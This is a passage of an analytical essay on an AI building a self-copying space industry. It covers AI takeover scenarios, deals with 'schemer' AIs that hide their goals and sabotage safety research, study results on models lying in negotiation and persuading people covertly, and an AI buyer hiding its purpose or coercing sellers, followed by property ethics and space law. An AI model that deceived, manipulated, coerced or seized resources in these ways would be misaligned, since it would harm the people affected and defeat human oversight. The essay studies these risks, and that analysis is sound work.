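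Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even if the Sun were much smaller. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He and Christiano therefore agree that the Sun's size isn't enough to protect people, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to have some small reason to keep them alive.

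A promise made during the launch phase could give the AI that reason. Keeping it would cost almost nothing, so the AI would need to value its word only a little. But an AI that made the promise only to get rockets would have no reason to go on paying even $77 once it had them.

Fear of other powers might also be enough. The AI might expect other AIs, or even an alien civilisation, to punish it for destroying Earth. Leaving the gap is worthwhile if

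p × L > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where p is the chance of punishment and L is the share of its resources that it would lose. If punishment would cost it 1% of everything, a chance of one in 22 million is enough. This assumes that the other power would find out, could do something about it and would be more likely to want people alive than dead. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human minds to aliens, but he doesn't count this as survival.

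Other powers could also make people less safe. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow an AI's growth by about a month. An AI with no rivals could ignore that delay, but if industry doubled every month, an AI that accepted the delay would end up half the size of a rival that didn't.

Soares also argues that an AI might remove people because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person for far less than a trillionth of its resources. This reply works for an AI that already controls much of the solar system, but an AI with only a newly independent factory would have far less to spare.

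### Could AIs settle elsewhere in peace?

Some people think humans and AIs could avoid conflict if the AIs left Earth. Earth is the only planet where people can live easily, while machines can work on the Moon or among the asteroids. If AIs moved there, they would compete with people for fewer things. An AI that didn't mind waiting might prefer a thousand years of peaceful building to a war it could lose.

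Conflict on Earth could harm even the winner. In the AXRP interview, Assadi notes that insurgents have often done great damage to much stronger opponents. Filan adds that AIs with more valuable property would have more to lose, but thinks they might also be much better at protecting it.

In other deals with AIs, people might not keep their side. An agreement to leave would solve that problem. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025), an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines people sincerely offering an AI half of all future resources. There may be only a 50% chance that they keep the promise, and the AI may halve the offer's value again because it can't trust its evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of those resources to the AI, just enough to deter it from attempting a takeover with a 10% chance of success.

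An AI with its own industry in space could take what it was promised without waiting for anyone on Earth, so it would have little reason to discount the offer and might accept a smaller one. People could also be generous. Finnveden thinks a tiny fraction of the universe's resources could support a trillion people living well on Earth. But many people would want more than that for their descendants, and he is hesitant about giving away half.

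The people who make the offer may also have no right to make it. For example, a company that could sell an AI a rocket couldn't give it Mars. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) notes that people alive today can't commit the resources of the far future, and that an AI company can't bargain for all of humanity.

An AI that left Earth would also still have access to the Sun. A settlement with it would need to limit how much sunlight it could collect, perhaps to a thousandth of the total, and let it send probes to other stars for more.

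The harder problem is that the AI would lose less in a conflict as it grows. When it leaves Earth, it may have one factory and good reason to avoid a fight. Decades later, it might be able to defeat Earth with almost no losses. The peace would last only if the AI still had a reason to prefer it then.

### Making a promise last

In most bargains, the side that performs first has to trust the other side. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris of Redwood Research (2025), proposes a deal in which people perform second. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing its own. Under the deal, the AI would reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the developer would offer to donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow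 until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The deal is meant for AIs with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it soon with a model that may have different goals. It may find better partners in people, who already exist and can negotiate, than in a future AI that might never reward it. Stastny and colleagues expect a powerful AI with large ambitions to ignore the offer and try to take over.

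Such deals can therefore help people before an AI leaves, for example by getting it to reveal that its planned successor is also likely to be a schemer. But they would do little to constrain an AI that had already left. Stastny and colleagues argue that an early AI would keep its bargain because it had a stake in a future that people controlled, but people would not control the future of an independent AI.

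Finnveden roughly estimates that if a leading company pledged 10% of its shares to pay AIs for cooperation, the chance of an AI takeover might fall by about 0.14 percentage points. He gets this figure by multiplying several guesses, including a 20% chance that AIs often turn out misaligned and hide it.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small deal that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus. The model could object to tasks it disliked and direct up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donations. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to raise objections with Fish, and the experiment didn't test whether an AI would keep a promise once nobody could enforce it.

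**Staged permission.** Governments could release the parts for a space industry in stages and inspect the industry before each release. The AI would also need to trust people less, because it would receive each shipment immediately. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours payments like these, which an AI can verify and people can't easily take back.

Good behaviour in the early stages may reveal little about the last one, as Gemini 3 Pro's ten rounds show. Suppose half of all AIs value keeping promises and the other half keep them only while they need Earth. If both kinds pass every inspection, an AI that has passed nine still has only a 50% chance of being the first kind. Governments could postpone the last stage by banning chip factories in space, but while this would keep the AI dependent on Earth for longer, it wouldn't make the AI keep its promises once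 that dependence ended.

People could own shares in the company that launches the seed and receive part of what it produces. Courts can enforce their claim while the company needs Earth, but afterwards the machines could stop paying.

The AI could instead leave a deposit on Earth that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Suppose the deposit is worth as much as the 100-tonne seed. By the time the swarm could take all the Sun's light, the industry would have doubled about 62 times. The deposit would then be worth about one part in five billion billion of the industry's value, and Earth's sunlight would be worth one part in 2.2 billion. The AI would therefore gain far more by taking the light than it would lose by giving up the deposit.

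A share that grew with the industry would stay large enough, but most of it would be in space. People would keep it once the AI no longer needed Earth only if they, or AIs loyal to them, controlled and could defend some of the collectors.

**Guarantees by other AIs.** Several AIs could agree to act together against any of them that harmed Earth. Their power to enforce the agreement wouldn't depend on supplies from Earth, so it could still hold once they no longer needed Earth. But they would need to reach space at about the same time, since an AI that started a few years late might be too small to stop one that started earlier.

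The AIs would also have to keep their own promises to people. Finnveden thinks deals with people look most promising when AIs have different values and find it hard to cooperate with one another. But that difficulty could also stop them from enforcing an agreement together. If they learned to cooperate well, they might agree to divide Earth's sunlight among themselves.

**Verified design.** People could try to build an AI that keeps its promises even when nobody can punish it, and check this before sending the last shipment. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a less ambitious proposal, which is to train AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Such an AI might accept a small payment rather than risk a failed rebellion. This would help during the launch phase, but a much stronger AI might be able to take Earth's sunlight at almost no risk, and would then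 need some other reason not to.

An AI that valued keeping its word would have a reason to honor the agreement even if no one enforced it. But people would have to identify such an AI correctly before it left. Stastny and colleagues hope that future tools will let people read an AI's motives, but they expect those tools to arrive after the first deals, so they would delay most of the payment. In a launch deal, people could delay the last shipment for the same reason.

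The AI's successors would have to keep the promise too, and an industry that grew for decades would probably replace its software many times. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. An AI that cared about its promise would have a reason to check that each replacement would keep it, but people on Earth might have no way to verify those checks.

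## When is a lawful deal also a free and fair one?

An AI might keep every promise it made in return for a rocket and still have obtained the rocket unfairly, even if the deal was legal. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant, Hector Organ, learned that the War of 1812 had ended and quickly bought a large stock of tobacco from a firm that hadn't heard. The firm's agent asked if there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently said nothing. Peace ended the British blockade, and the price soon rose by 30–50%. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court held that a buyer has no general duty to share such news, although he must not mislead the seller.

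An AI that kept quiet about its plans might therefore have a valid contract for a launch. Morally valid consent usually requires more. The seller needs adequate information and a tolerable alternative to agreeing, and the buyer must not deceive or coerce the seller.

### A buyer that hides its purpose

Suppose an AI, working through a company, pays $600 million to land 100 tonnes of equipment near a lunar pole. The contract accurately describes the cargo as mining machinery. But the machinery can also build copies of itself, and the AI plans to use the copies to collect a large share of the Sun's light.

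Sellers don't usually need to know a buyer's plans, just as a shop can sell a hammer without asking what it's for. Organ's silence affected only the price, since the firm wanted to sell its tobacco to someone. The AI's silence matters more because the launch company might have refused to sell at any price.

Medicine has a stricter rule, which requires a surgeon to tell a patient about risks that could change the patient's decision, partly because the patient has no other good way to learn of them. A launch company would be in a similar position to the patient if an AI buyer understood self-copying machinery far better than the company's engineers did. But disclosure may not be enough. Even if the AI handed over 10,000 pages of accurate designs, the company might still be unable to work out what the machines would become.

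The company could ask for a warranty instead, such as a written statement that the machines can't make more than half of their own parts. A false statement would be deception, which the law punishes more readily than silence. The phrase "mining machinery" is accurate, but it is arguably deceptive too, because the AI chose it to mislead.

Some models lie readily when they bargain, as the vending-machine tests showed. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models negotiate with one another and used other models to judge when they lied. Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was about 40%, and Grok 4's was 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in talks about several issues to 50% when only a price was at stake. The researchers suspect haggling over a price encourages lies because much of it depends on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival's offer. A buyer's purpose is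 at least as hard to check. All these models are older than today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

Coercion is a separate problem from hiding a purpose. A buyer can coerce a seller by threatening to leave it worse off, but not by offering a high price. For example, the launch company might already use the AI's software to run its factory. If the AI offers a discount on the software in return for a flight, the company can decline and carry on as before. But if the AI threatens to switch the software off when a rocket is half built, the company may have to agree. That threat could be lawful if the software contract lets either side cancel without notice.

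A company with plenty of customers can turn the AI away, but one close to bankruptcy may have to sell. Competition can also make a refusal pointless. Suppose any of ten launch companies could earn $100 million by selling to the AI, but if one sold, all ten would later lose $1 billion each in business to the AI's new industry. A company that expects a rival to sell gives up $100 million by refusing and prevents nothing. One of them will probably sell, though all ten would prefer that nobody did. This is less of a worry while a single firm provides nearly all cheap heavy launch.

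These conditions would also apply to an AI's promises, if an AI can consent at all. An AI that accepts limits on its expansion because its developer would otherwise delete it has no tolerable alternative. People who relied on that promise would have a weaker moral claim than if the AI had been free to refuse.

### Could an AI talk a seller into it?

Persuasion is compatible with consent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But a very capable persuader may produce reasons faster than anyone can inspect them.

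*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI. The researchers didn't tell them which. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

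The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it provided more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than champion debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. A launch company could therefore protect itself by insisting on short messages, long pauses and outside fact-checkers, though the AI might still be as persuasive as those champions.

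When the researchers asked people about the same policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be a serious weakness in an election campaign, but a launch contract needs only one signature, and the seed could be on the Moon before the seller had second thoughts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory and that a later correction could undo the effect, but correcting a seller's beliefs after a launch wouldn't bring the rocket back.

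Hidden persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

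This result makes it less likely that an AI could win over a launch company's staff by dropping hints for months. Velez and his co-authors argue that laboratory studies exaggerate the danger to democracy because chatbots can't force people to sit through a persuasive conversation. But the result is less reassuring about negotiations, because a company that wants a customer will sit through such a conversation willingly.

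Neither study tested a sale, however. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donors risked at most £1. A company selling a $600 million launch has lawyers, engineers and much more to lose. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they also had GPT-5 bargain with trained business students. When buying a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Suppose a launch company would accept as little as $400 million and an AI would pay up to $900 million. If the AI took the same share, it would pay about $600 million, instead of the $650 million that an even split would give. The company would still gain about $200 million, so the uneven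 split wouldn't make its consent invalid. In a job negotiation over several issues, GPT-5 got slightly less than the students, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The seller might also ask its own AI for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of those who used a search page and 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that promoted such books. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, 40.7% picked one, and only 14.6% of this group reported noticing any bias. A book is a trivial purchase, but the experiment suggests that a seller should find out who controls its adviser, especially if the adviser and the buyer run on the same model.

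Telling people about the bias didn't help much in the bookshop, where 55.5% still chose a sponsored title despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label. Disclosure worked better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of political persuasion. The stronger disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues, by at least an estimated 2 points on each. A rule that AI buyers must state their purpose could therefore do some good, if someone checked the statement.

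### People outside the deal

Even if buyer and seller agree freely, the launch affects people who had no say. SpaceX launches Starship from Starbase, next to Boca Chica Beach in south Texas. Texans have had a legal right to reach state-owned beaches freely since 1959, as Justice Huddle of the Texas Supreme Court recounts, and in 2009 voters added beach access to the state constitution. But a 2013 law lets officials close the beach for launches. The environmental group SaveRGV sued over the closures in 2021, and the Sierra Club and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas joined the case.

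*Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures* (Langford and Lindell, 2026) reports that the groups lost unanimously in June 2026 because the amendment gives private parties no right to sue. The court didn't decide whether the closures violate the constitution, and it left the tribe free to argue in a separate case that the closures interfere with its religion. Only a public body can sue over the closures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX’s Blasts Allowed Near Public Beach by Texas Top Court* (2026), but the state and county were defending the launches. Beachgoers therefore have a constitutional right that they can't enforce themselves.

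A second dispute concerns the land around the site. Conservation groups and a Native American tribe sued the US Fish and Wildlife Service to stop it from trading more than 700 acres of protected land to SpaceX, as Ardary (2026) reports in *Lawsuit seeks to stop SpaceX land exchange near Texas wildlife refuge*. SpaceX would give 683 acres of private land in return. In September a federal court declined to block the exchange, as Rowe (2026) reports in *Federal court allows SpaceX and Federal Government to proceed with Texas land*.

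Elected officials consented on the public's behalf, which is a reasonable defence of the deal if they knew what they were approving. No democracy can give every beachgoer a veto, and many residents may welcome the jobs. But if an AI had hidden the purpose of its cargo, the officials would have been as badly informed as the seller.

A data centre's purpose can matter to its neighbours. Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, describe how Ypsilanti Township in Michigan refused to host a data centre that would support nuclear research at Los Alamos. They interpret the refusal as a moral objection to the research as well as a complaint about a bad deal. The township could raise that moral objection only because it knew what the computers were for.

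Local opposition blocked or stalled 48 US projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025, according to a count cited by Tsui and Martin. They worry that moving data centres into orbit would weaken such opposition, because no residents there would face rising electricity bills or noise. During the launch phase, though, the factories and launch sites would still be on Earth.

Higher electricity bills are a harder case than noise or pollution. If a data centre raises the local price by one cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $100 more. Every large buyer raises prices a little, and economists usually treat this differently from pollution because the extra money goes to other people, such as the owners of power stations, but that doesn't help a family that can't afford the increase. A buyer could avoid the problem by paying for new power stations and transmission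 lines.

The people affected by a deal to put satellites in orbit may live anywhere. The Space Review reports more than 24,000 tracked objects in low orbit in 2025, 76% more than in 2019. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in six months, or about 800 a day. The number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the number of satellites, so a hundred times as many satellites in the same orbits would form 10,000 times as many pairs. Operators can reduce the danger by spacing satellites carefully, but debris from one accident could destroy the weather satellite of a country that had no part in the deal.

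Satellites also spoil the view of the night sky. Astronomers have asked operators to keep them at magnitude 7 or fainter, just beyond what people can see with the naked eye. Data-centre satellites need large solar panels, and one that reflected ten times as much light as that limit allows would be 2.5 magnitudes brighter and easy to see from a dark place. No one owns the view, so no one can charge for it or refuse to sell it.

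### What human rights require of the companies

Several of these harms involve recognised human rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects religious practice and minority cultures, which is relevant to the tribe at Boca Chica. It also protects the right to hold opinions without interference, which covert manipulation might violate. Another covenant, on economic and social rights, covers health and an adequate standard of living, though the United States has never ratified it. The UN's declaration on indigenous peoples calls on states to seek those peoples' free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands.

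The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and to try to prevent abuses directly linked to their services through a business partner. A company should investigate the risks in advance, consult the people who may be harmed, act on what it learns and report the results. It should help to repair any harm it has caused. If a customer is causing the harm, the company should use its influence to stop it, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

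By this standard, a launch company that never asks what the cargo is for has fallen short, even if its contract is lawful. To meet the standard, it would have to look into the AI's plans and talk to people near the launch site, and perhaps to other satellite operators. But the principles aren't legally binding, and they apply to states and businesses, so they cover an AI only through the company it uses. They offer little help with the asteroids, because no human rights treaty gives each person a share of them.

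### Who may take an asteroid?

Paying a fair price for a rocket entitles the AI to the rocket, but its right to the resources it reaches with that rocket needs a separate justification. Treaties may settle whether it can lawfully keep what it digs up, but a law can be unjust.

John Locke gave the best-known justification for taking unowned things in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people own their labour, so when they mix it with something unowned, such as wild fruit or a field, they come to own it. He added the condition, or proviso, that "enough, and as good" must be left for others. He also held that a master owns the turf his servant has cut. If an AI is its developer's property, Locke's theory would presumably give the asteroid to the developer.

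Claiming the first asteroid easily passes Locke's test, since there are at least a million others. The economist David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, expects that people won't run out of asteroids for centuries, and suggests that landing on one might be enough to claim it. A self-copying industry could use them up much faster. If it doubled every year, it would go from using a seventh of the asteroid belt to all of it in less than three years.

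Friedman points out that an unobstructed view of the Sun would also become scarce once collectors surrounded it. He warns that letting people claim things by arriving first encourages a wasteful race, as may have happened when settlers rushed to claim land in the American West.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a problem with Locke's proviso, which requires anyone who takes something to leave enough and as good for others. Whoever takes the last asteroid leaves none for anyone else, so the proviso forbids taking it. Whoever takes the second-to-last asteroid therefore leaves none that anyone else may rightfully take, so that is forbidden too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier asteroid, including the first, so a strict proviso forbids anyone to take any resource in finite supply.

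Nozick therefore proposed a weaker test. A person may take something if nobody ends up worse off than if everyone had remained free to use it. This rules out shading Earth, because people would lose sunlight they already use. It would probably allow the AI to take every asteroid, since hardly anyone benefits from them now. At most, the AI might owe something to countries that would otherwise have mined a few.

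G. A. Cohen, a left-wing philosopher, objected that Nozick had compared private ownership with only one alternative. Suppose industry in the asteroid belt produces $1,000 trillion a year and the AI gives each person $1. Everyone is better off than if the asteroids had stayed untouched. But if humanity had owned them jointly and leased them out for half the output, each of eight billion people would receive $62,500 a year. On Nozick's test, the AI owes people nothing for the difference.

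Left-libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner, agree with Nozick that people own themselves but think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Anyone who takes more than an equal share owes the others compensation. If eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would get about 48 million gigawatts, more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. The AI could collect a lot of power by leasing people's shares, and even a tiny rent would make the owners rich.

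The size of an equal share depends on who is entitled to one. If AIs are included and one AI makes eight trillion copies of itself, each human's share shrinks to about a thousandth of what it was. Future generations have a claim as well, and no one can know how many people there will be. Someone would also have to collect the rent, which would get harder once the industry no longer needed Earth.

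### Can fair trades add up to an unjust monopoly?

Nozick's most famous example starts with any distribution of wealth the reader considers fair. A million basketball fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Wealth is now unequal, but the fans gave up the money willingly and got what they paid for. Nozick concludes that the new distribution must be fair too, and that preserving the old one would mean constantly interfering with what people choose to do.

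An AI could raise the money for a launch in the same way. If a million customers each paid $600 more than it cost to serve them, the AI would have the $600 million it needed to land a seed. Each customer might be delighted with the service. None of them would have agreed to let the AI take most of the solar system, but on Nozick's view it wouldn't need their agreement, since the solar system didn't belong to them.

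Cohen replied in 1977 that the fans may not have thought about what they were doing. Money buys power as well as pleasure, and people who value living among equals might refuse to pay if they saw what their payments would lead to. The AI's customers know less than the fans, who knew that Chamberlain was going to play basketball. Knowing more might not change much, though, because a customer who refused would reduce the AI's funds by only a millionth and would have to go without a useful service.

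Cohen also considered people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born. Nozick answered that they still have everything they had before. But what people can do with their property depends on what others have. A small country can't use its savings to launch a satellite if a rich AI has bought every flight.

The example therefore doesn't prove that free trades always lead to a just result, and Cohen's reply doesn't prove that governments should block them. Governments could tax very large fortunes, or limit how many flights one buyer can reserve, and still allow most of the trades. Nozick would have objected to the tax, since he compared taxes on earnings to forced labour.

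Nozick's own theory also restricts monopolies. He argued that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, and that the same limit applies after property changes hands, even if someone buys every water hole through honest deals. The rule would prevent an AI from buying up everything people needed to live, but it wouldn't stop one from owning nearly all the energy in the solar system, as long as people were no worse off than if nobody had owned it.

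### Living at another's mercy

Suppose the AI has met all these conditions by telling the truth, compensating its neighbours, paying rent on what it took and leaving a gap in its collectors for Earth's sunlight. People could be rich and safe, but the AI could still close the gap whenever it wanted.

Philosophers in the republican tradition consider this a wrong in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. He calls this domination. The slave of a kind master may live comfortably, but only for as long as the master chooses. The slave also learns to flatter the master and keep complaints to himself, and people who depended on an AI for sunlight might do the same.

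The Space Review gives a small example from the conflict between Iran and the United States, when commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government. Customers may have been satisfied with their contracts before then, but they depended on a decision in Washington over which they had no influence. The same would be true of countries that rented computing power from another country's satellites.

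Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter think the probability of interference is what matters. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of closing the gap each year, it has only about a 0.1% chance of doing so within a thousand years. Many people accept greater dangers from their own governments. On this view, an AI with reliably good values hardly reduces anyone's freedom.

The critics also note that domination is hard to avoid, since any large enough group could overpower a single person. Pettit answers that power doesn't dominate people if they control how it is used. Police can arrest a citizen, but courts and voters can hold the police to account. For the AI's power over sunlight to be acceptable, people would need a comparable way to restrain it, such as collectors of their own or a court whose rulings it couldn't ignore.

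If AIs have interests that matter morally, a republican who objects to an AI's unchecked control over Earth's sunlight would also have to object to a developer's unchecked control over an AI. The developer can retrain or delete the AI at will, so the AI is at the developer's mercy even if the developer is kind. Courts that protected both people and AIs would answer the objection, but today an AI has no right to bring a case.

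## What do the laws on launches and space resources require?

An American company that wanted to send a seed to an asteroid would need several permits before launch and hardly any afterwards. The officials who grant them mainly check whether the rocket could hit someone or the spacecraft could interfere with another operator's signals, but they don't decide whether taking the asteroid would be just.

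Suppose the company builds a 100-tonne seed in California, launches it from Texas and lands it on an asteroid, where it starts to copy itself. The main US rules at each stage are these:

| Stage | Main rule | What officials can consider |
|---|---|---|
| Building the seed | Ordinary law on property, contracts and workplace safety | Rarely its purpose in space |
| Communicating with it | Radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Interference, debris and the public interest |
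| Launching it | Licence and payload review from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Public safety, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations |
| Crossing space | Registration with the United Nations | Nothing, since registration is only a record |
| Mining the asteroid | A 2015 law on who owns extracted material | Unclear, since no agency has firm authority over the mission |
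| Copying itself and collecting sunlight | No specific rule | Nothing specific |

A company needs a US export licence to ship advanced AI chips to some countries, but not to launch them into space, because federal law doesn't count a launch as an export. The seed could therefore carry as many chips as its owner could buy.

### The Outer Space Treaty

More than a hundred states, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty binds governments, so it affects companies mainly through national law.

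Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Governments haven't treated the benefit requirement as a duty to share profits. When the US Senate considered the treaty, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that the United States would decide for itself how to share the benefits of its space activities.

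Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars nations from appropriating space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Because the article mentions only nations, some supporters of private property in space think a company could claim an asteroid. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”* explains that most lawyers disagree because a government is responsible for what its companies do in space, so a company's claim would count as its government's.

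The treaty doesn't define "celestial body". Most lawyers include everything from stars to meteoroids, but The Space Review quotes a narrower definition from the 1960s that covers only natural objects people can't move from their orbits. Under that definition, a small asteroid would lose its protection as a celestial body once someone had a machine that could push it out of its orbit.

Article VI requires a government to authorise its companies' activities in space and to supervise them continually. With an ordinary satellite, this mostly means checking that the operator follows its licence. With a seed, the government would have to supervise a factory many light-minutes away that made its own decisions, and then every copy of that factory. The treaty doesn't specify how closely a government has to supervise, or what it must do if it loses control.

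Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site is liable for damage the object causes to other countries. A 1972 convention makes the state pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, but for damage in space only if someone was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had asked for.

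The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health or loss of property. Mining an asteroid causes none of these, since nobody owns the asteroid. If a swarm of collectors shaded Earth and crops failed, the farmers' governments could argue that the swarm had damaged property on the ground. They would have to show that the convention covers harm from blocked sunlight, which no state has tried to do.

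Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction over it, and the object's ownership stays the same wherever it goes. As The Space Review notes, this rules out the kind of salvage maritime law allows, so another country couldn't simply take over a seed its owner had abandoned.

But Article VIII covers objects "launched into outer space", and a self-copying industry with high closure would have made most of its equipment in space. The article also mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", though its drafters presumably meant people assembling parts they had brought with them. A government that wanted to control the copies could instead rely on Article VI, which covers a company's activities whatever its machines are made of.

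Another provision, Article XII, opens stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other member states that give notice and offer the same access in return. A rival government that could reach an asteroid could therefore ask to inspect a factory there. The article wouldn't cover solar collectors orbiting the Sun, because they aren't on a celestial body.

### What launch officials may consider

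The FAA licenses private launches in the United States. It also reviews the payload, unless the US government owns it or another agency already regulates it. The FAA asks who owns the payload, what hazardous materials it contains, where it is going and what it will do there. It then consults other agencies, including the Defense Department, the State Department and NASA.

The FAA can refuse a payload that would endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's treaty obligations. National security is a broad ground, so if the Defense Department believed that a self-copying factory could escape human control, the FAA could probably stop the launch. But the rules don't require officials to ask whether a machine can copy itself or whether an AI will direct it, and an applicant could truthfully describe the seed as mining equipment. Officials also can't refuse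 a payload just because its owner might become too rich.

In 2016, a company called Moon Express wanted to land a small spacecraft on the Moon, but no US agency was responsible for approving such a mission. The company volunteered extra information and promises, and the FAA used its payload review to approve the plan. The FAA made clear that the approval applied only to that mission, which never flew.

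The gap remains ten years later. According to The Space Review, the FAA has expressly said Congress hasn't given it authority to approve a mission to collect space resources. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* describes nearly a decade of attempts in Congress to pass a comprehensive law on commercial space activities. An executive order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising novel missions, but a president can't give an agency powers that only Congress can grant.

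Article VI requires the US government to authorise and supervise a company that mines an asteroid, but no agency clearly has the power to do so. A company that got its launch and radio licences could still go ahead without breaking any law, and the government would then risk breaking the treaty.

### Who owns what a miner digs up?

In 2015 Congress gave US citizens the right to own, use and sell any resources they extract from asteroids or elsewhere in space. The law applies to non-living resources, including water and minerals. It includes a disclaimer that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body.

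Space mining is usually compared to fishing on the high seas. No country owns the high seas, but a crew owns the fish it catches there. Similarly, a miner could own a tonne of iron without owning the asteroid it came from, and could occupy the site only while working there. The argument depends on reading Article II as a ban on owning celestial bodies, but not on taking their contents. The Space Review calls this the consensus position, but also an "end-run" around the treaty.

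It raises several objections. An asteroid's iron doesn't replenish itself as fish do, so each tonne that one miner takes leaves less for everyone else. A mine can also cover an entire small asteroid, which keeps others out as effectively as ownership would. And if a government sends help to protect its company's mine, other countries could see this as an exercise of sovereignty.

The fishing comparison is weakest for a self-copying industry, because it might consume the entire asteroid. The industry's owner would then have every tonne, and no celestial body would remain for anyone to claim. It would be strange if the treaty prohibited owning an asteroid but allowed a company to own everything it was made of.

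Other countries have copied the American approach, with some differences. Luxembourg's 2017 law declares that people can appropriate space resources, and requires a company to get ministers' approval for each mission. The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2019 that also requires a permit. Under Japan's 2021 law, a company owns what it extracts if it follows a government-approved plan.

Japan is the only country that has authorised such a mission, according to The Space Review. The Tokyo company ispace planned to collect lunar soil and sell it to NASA for $5,000, but its lander crashed in 2023. A second lander crashed in 2025, so nobody has yet tested the law by completing a sale.

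The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, are a set of principles for exploring the Moon. More than 50 countries have signed them. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also expect to announce "safety zones" around their operations and to consult one another about these zones. The accords are not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has signed them.

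The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes the opposite approach. It covers every celestial body in the solar system except Earth and declares their resources the "common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person can own these resources while they are in place. When mining is about to become feasible, the members must set up an international system that shares the benefits fairly, with special attention to poorer countries. Meanwhile, members may use local materials to support scientific missions.

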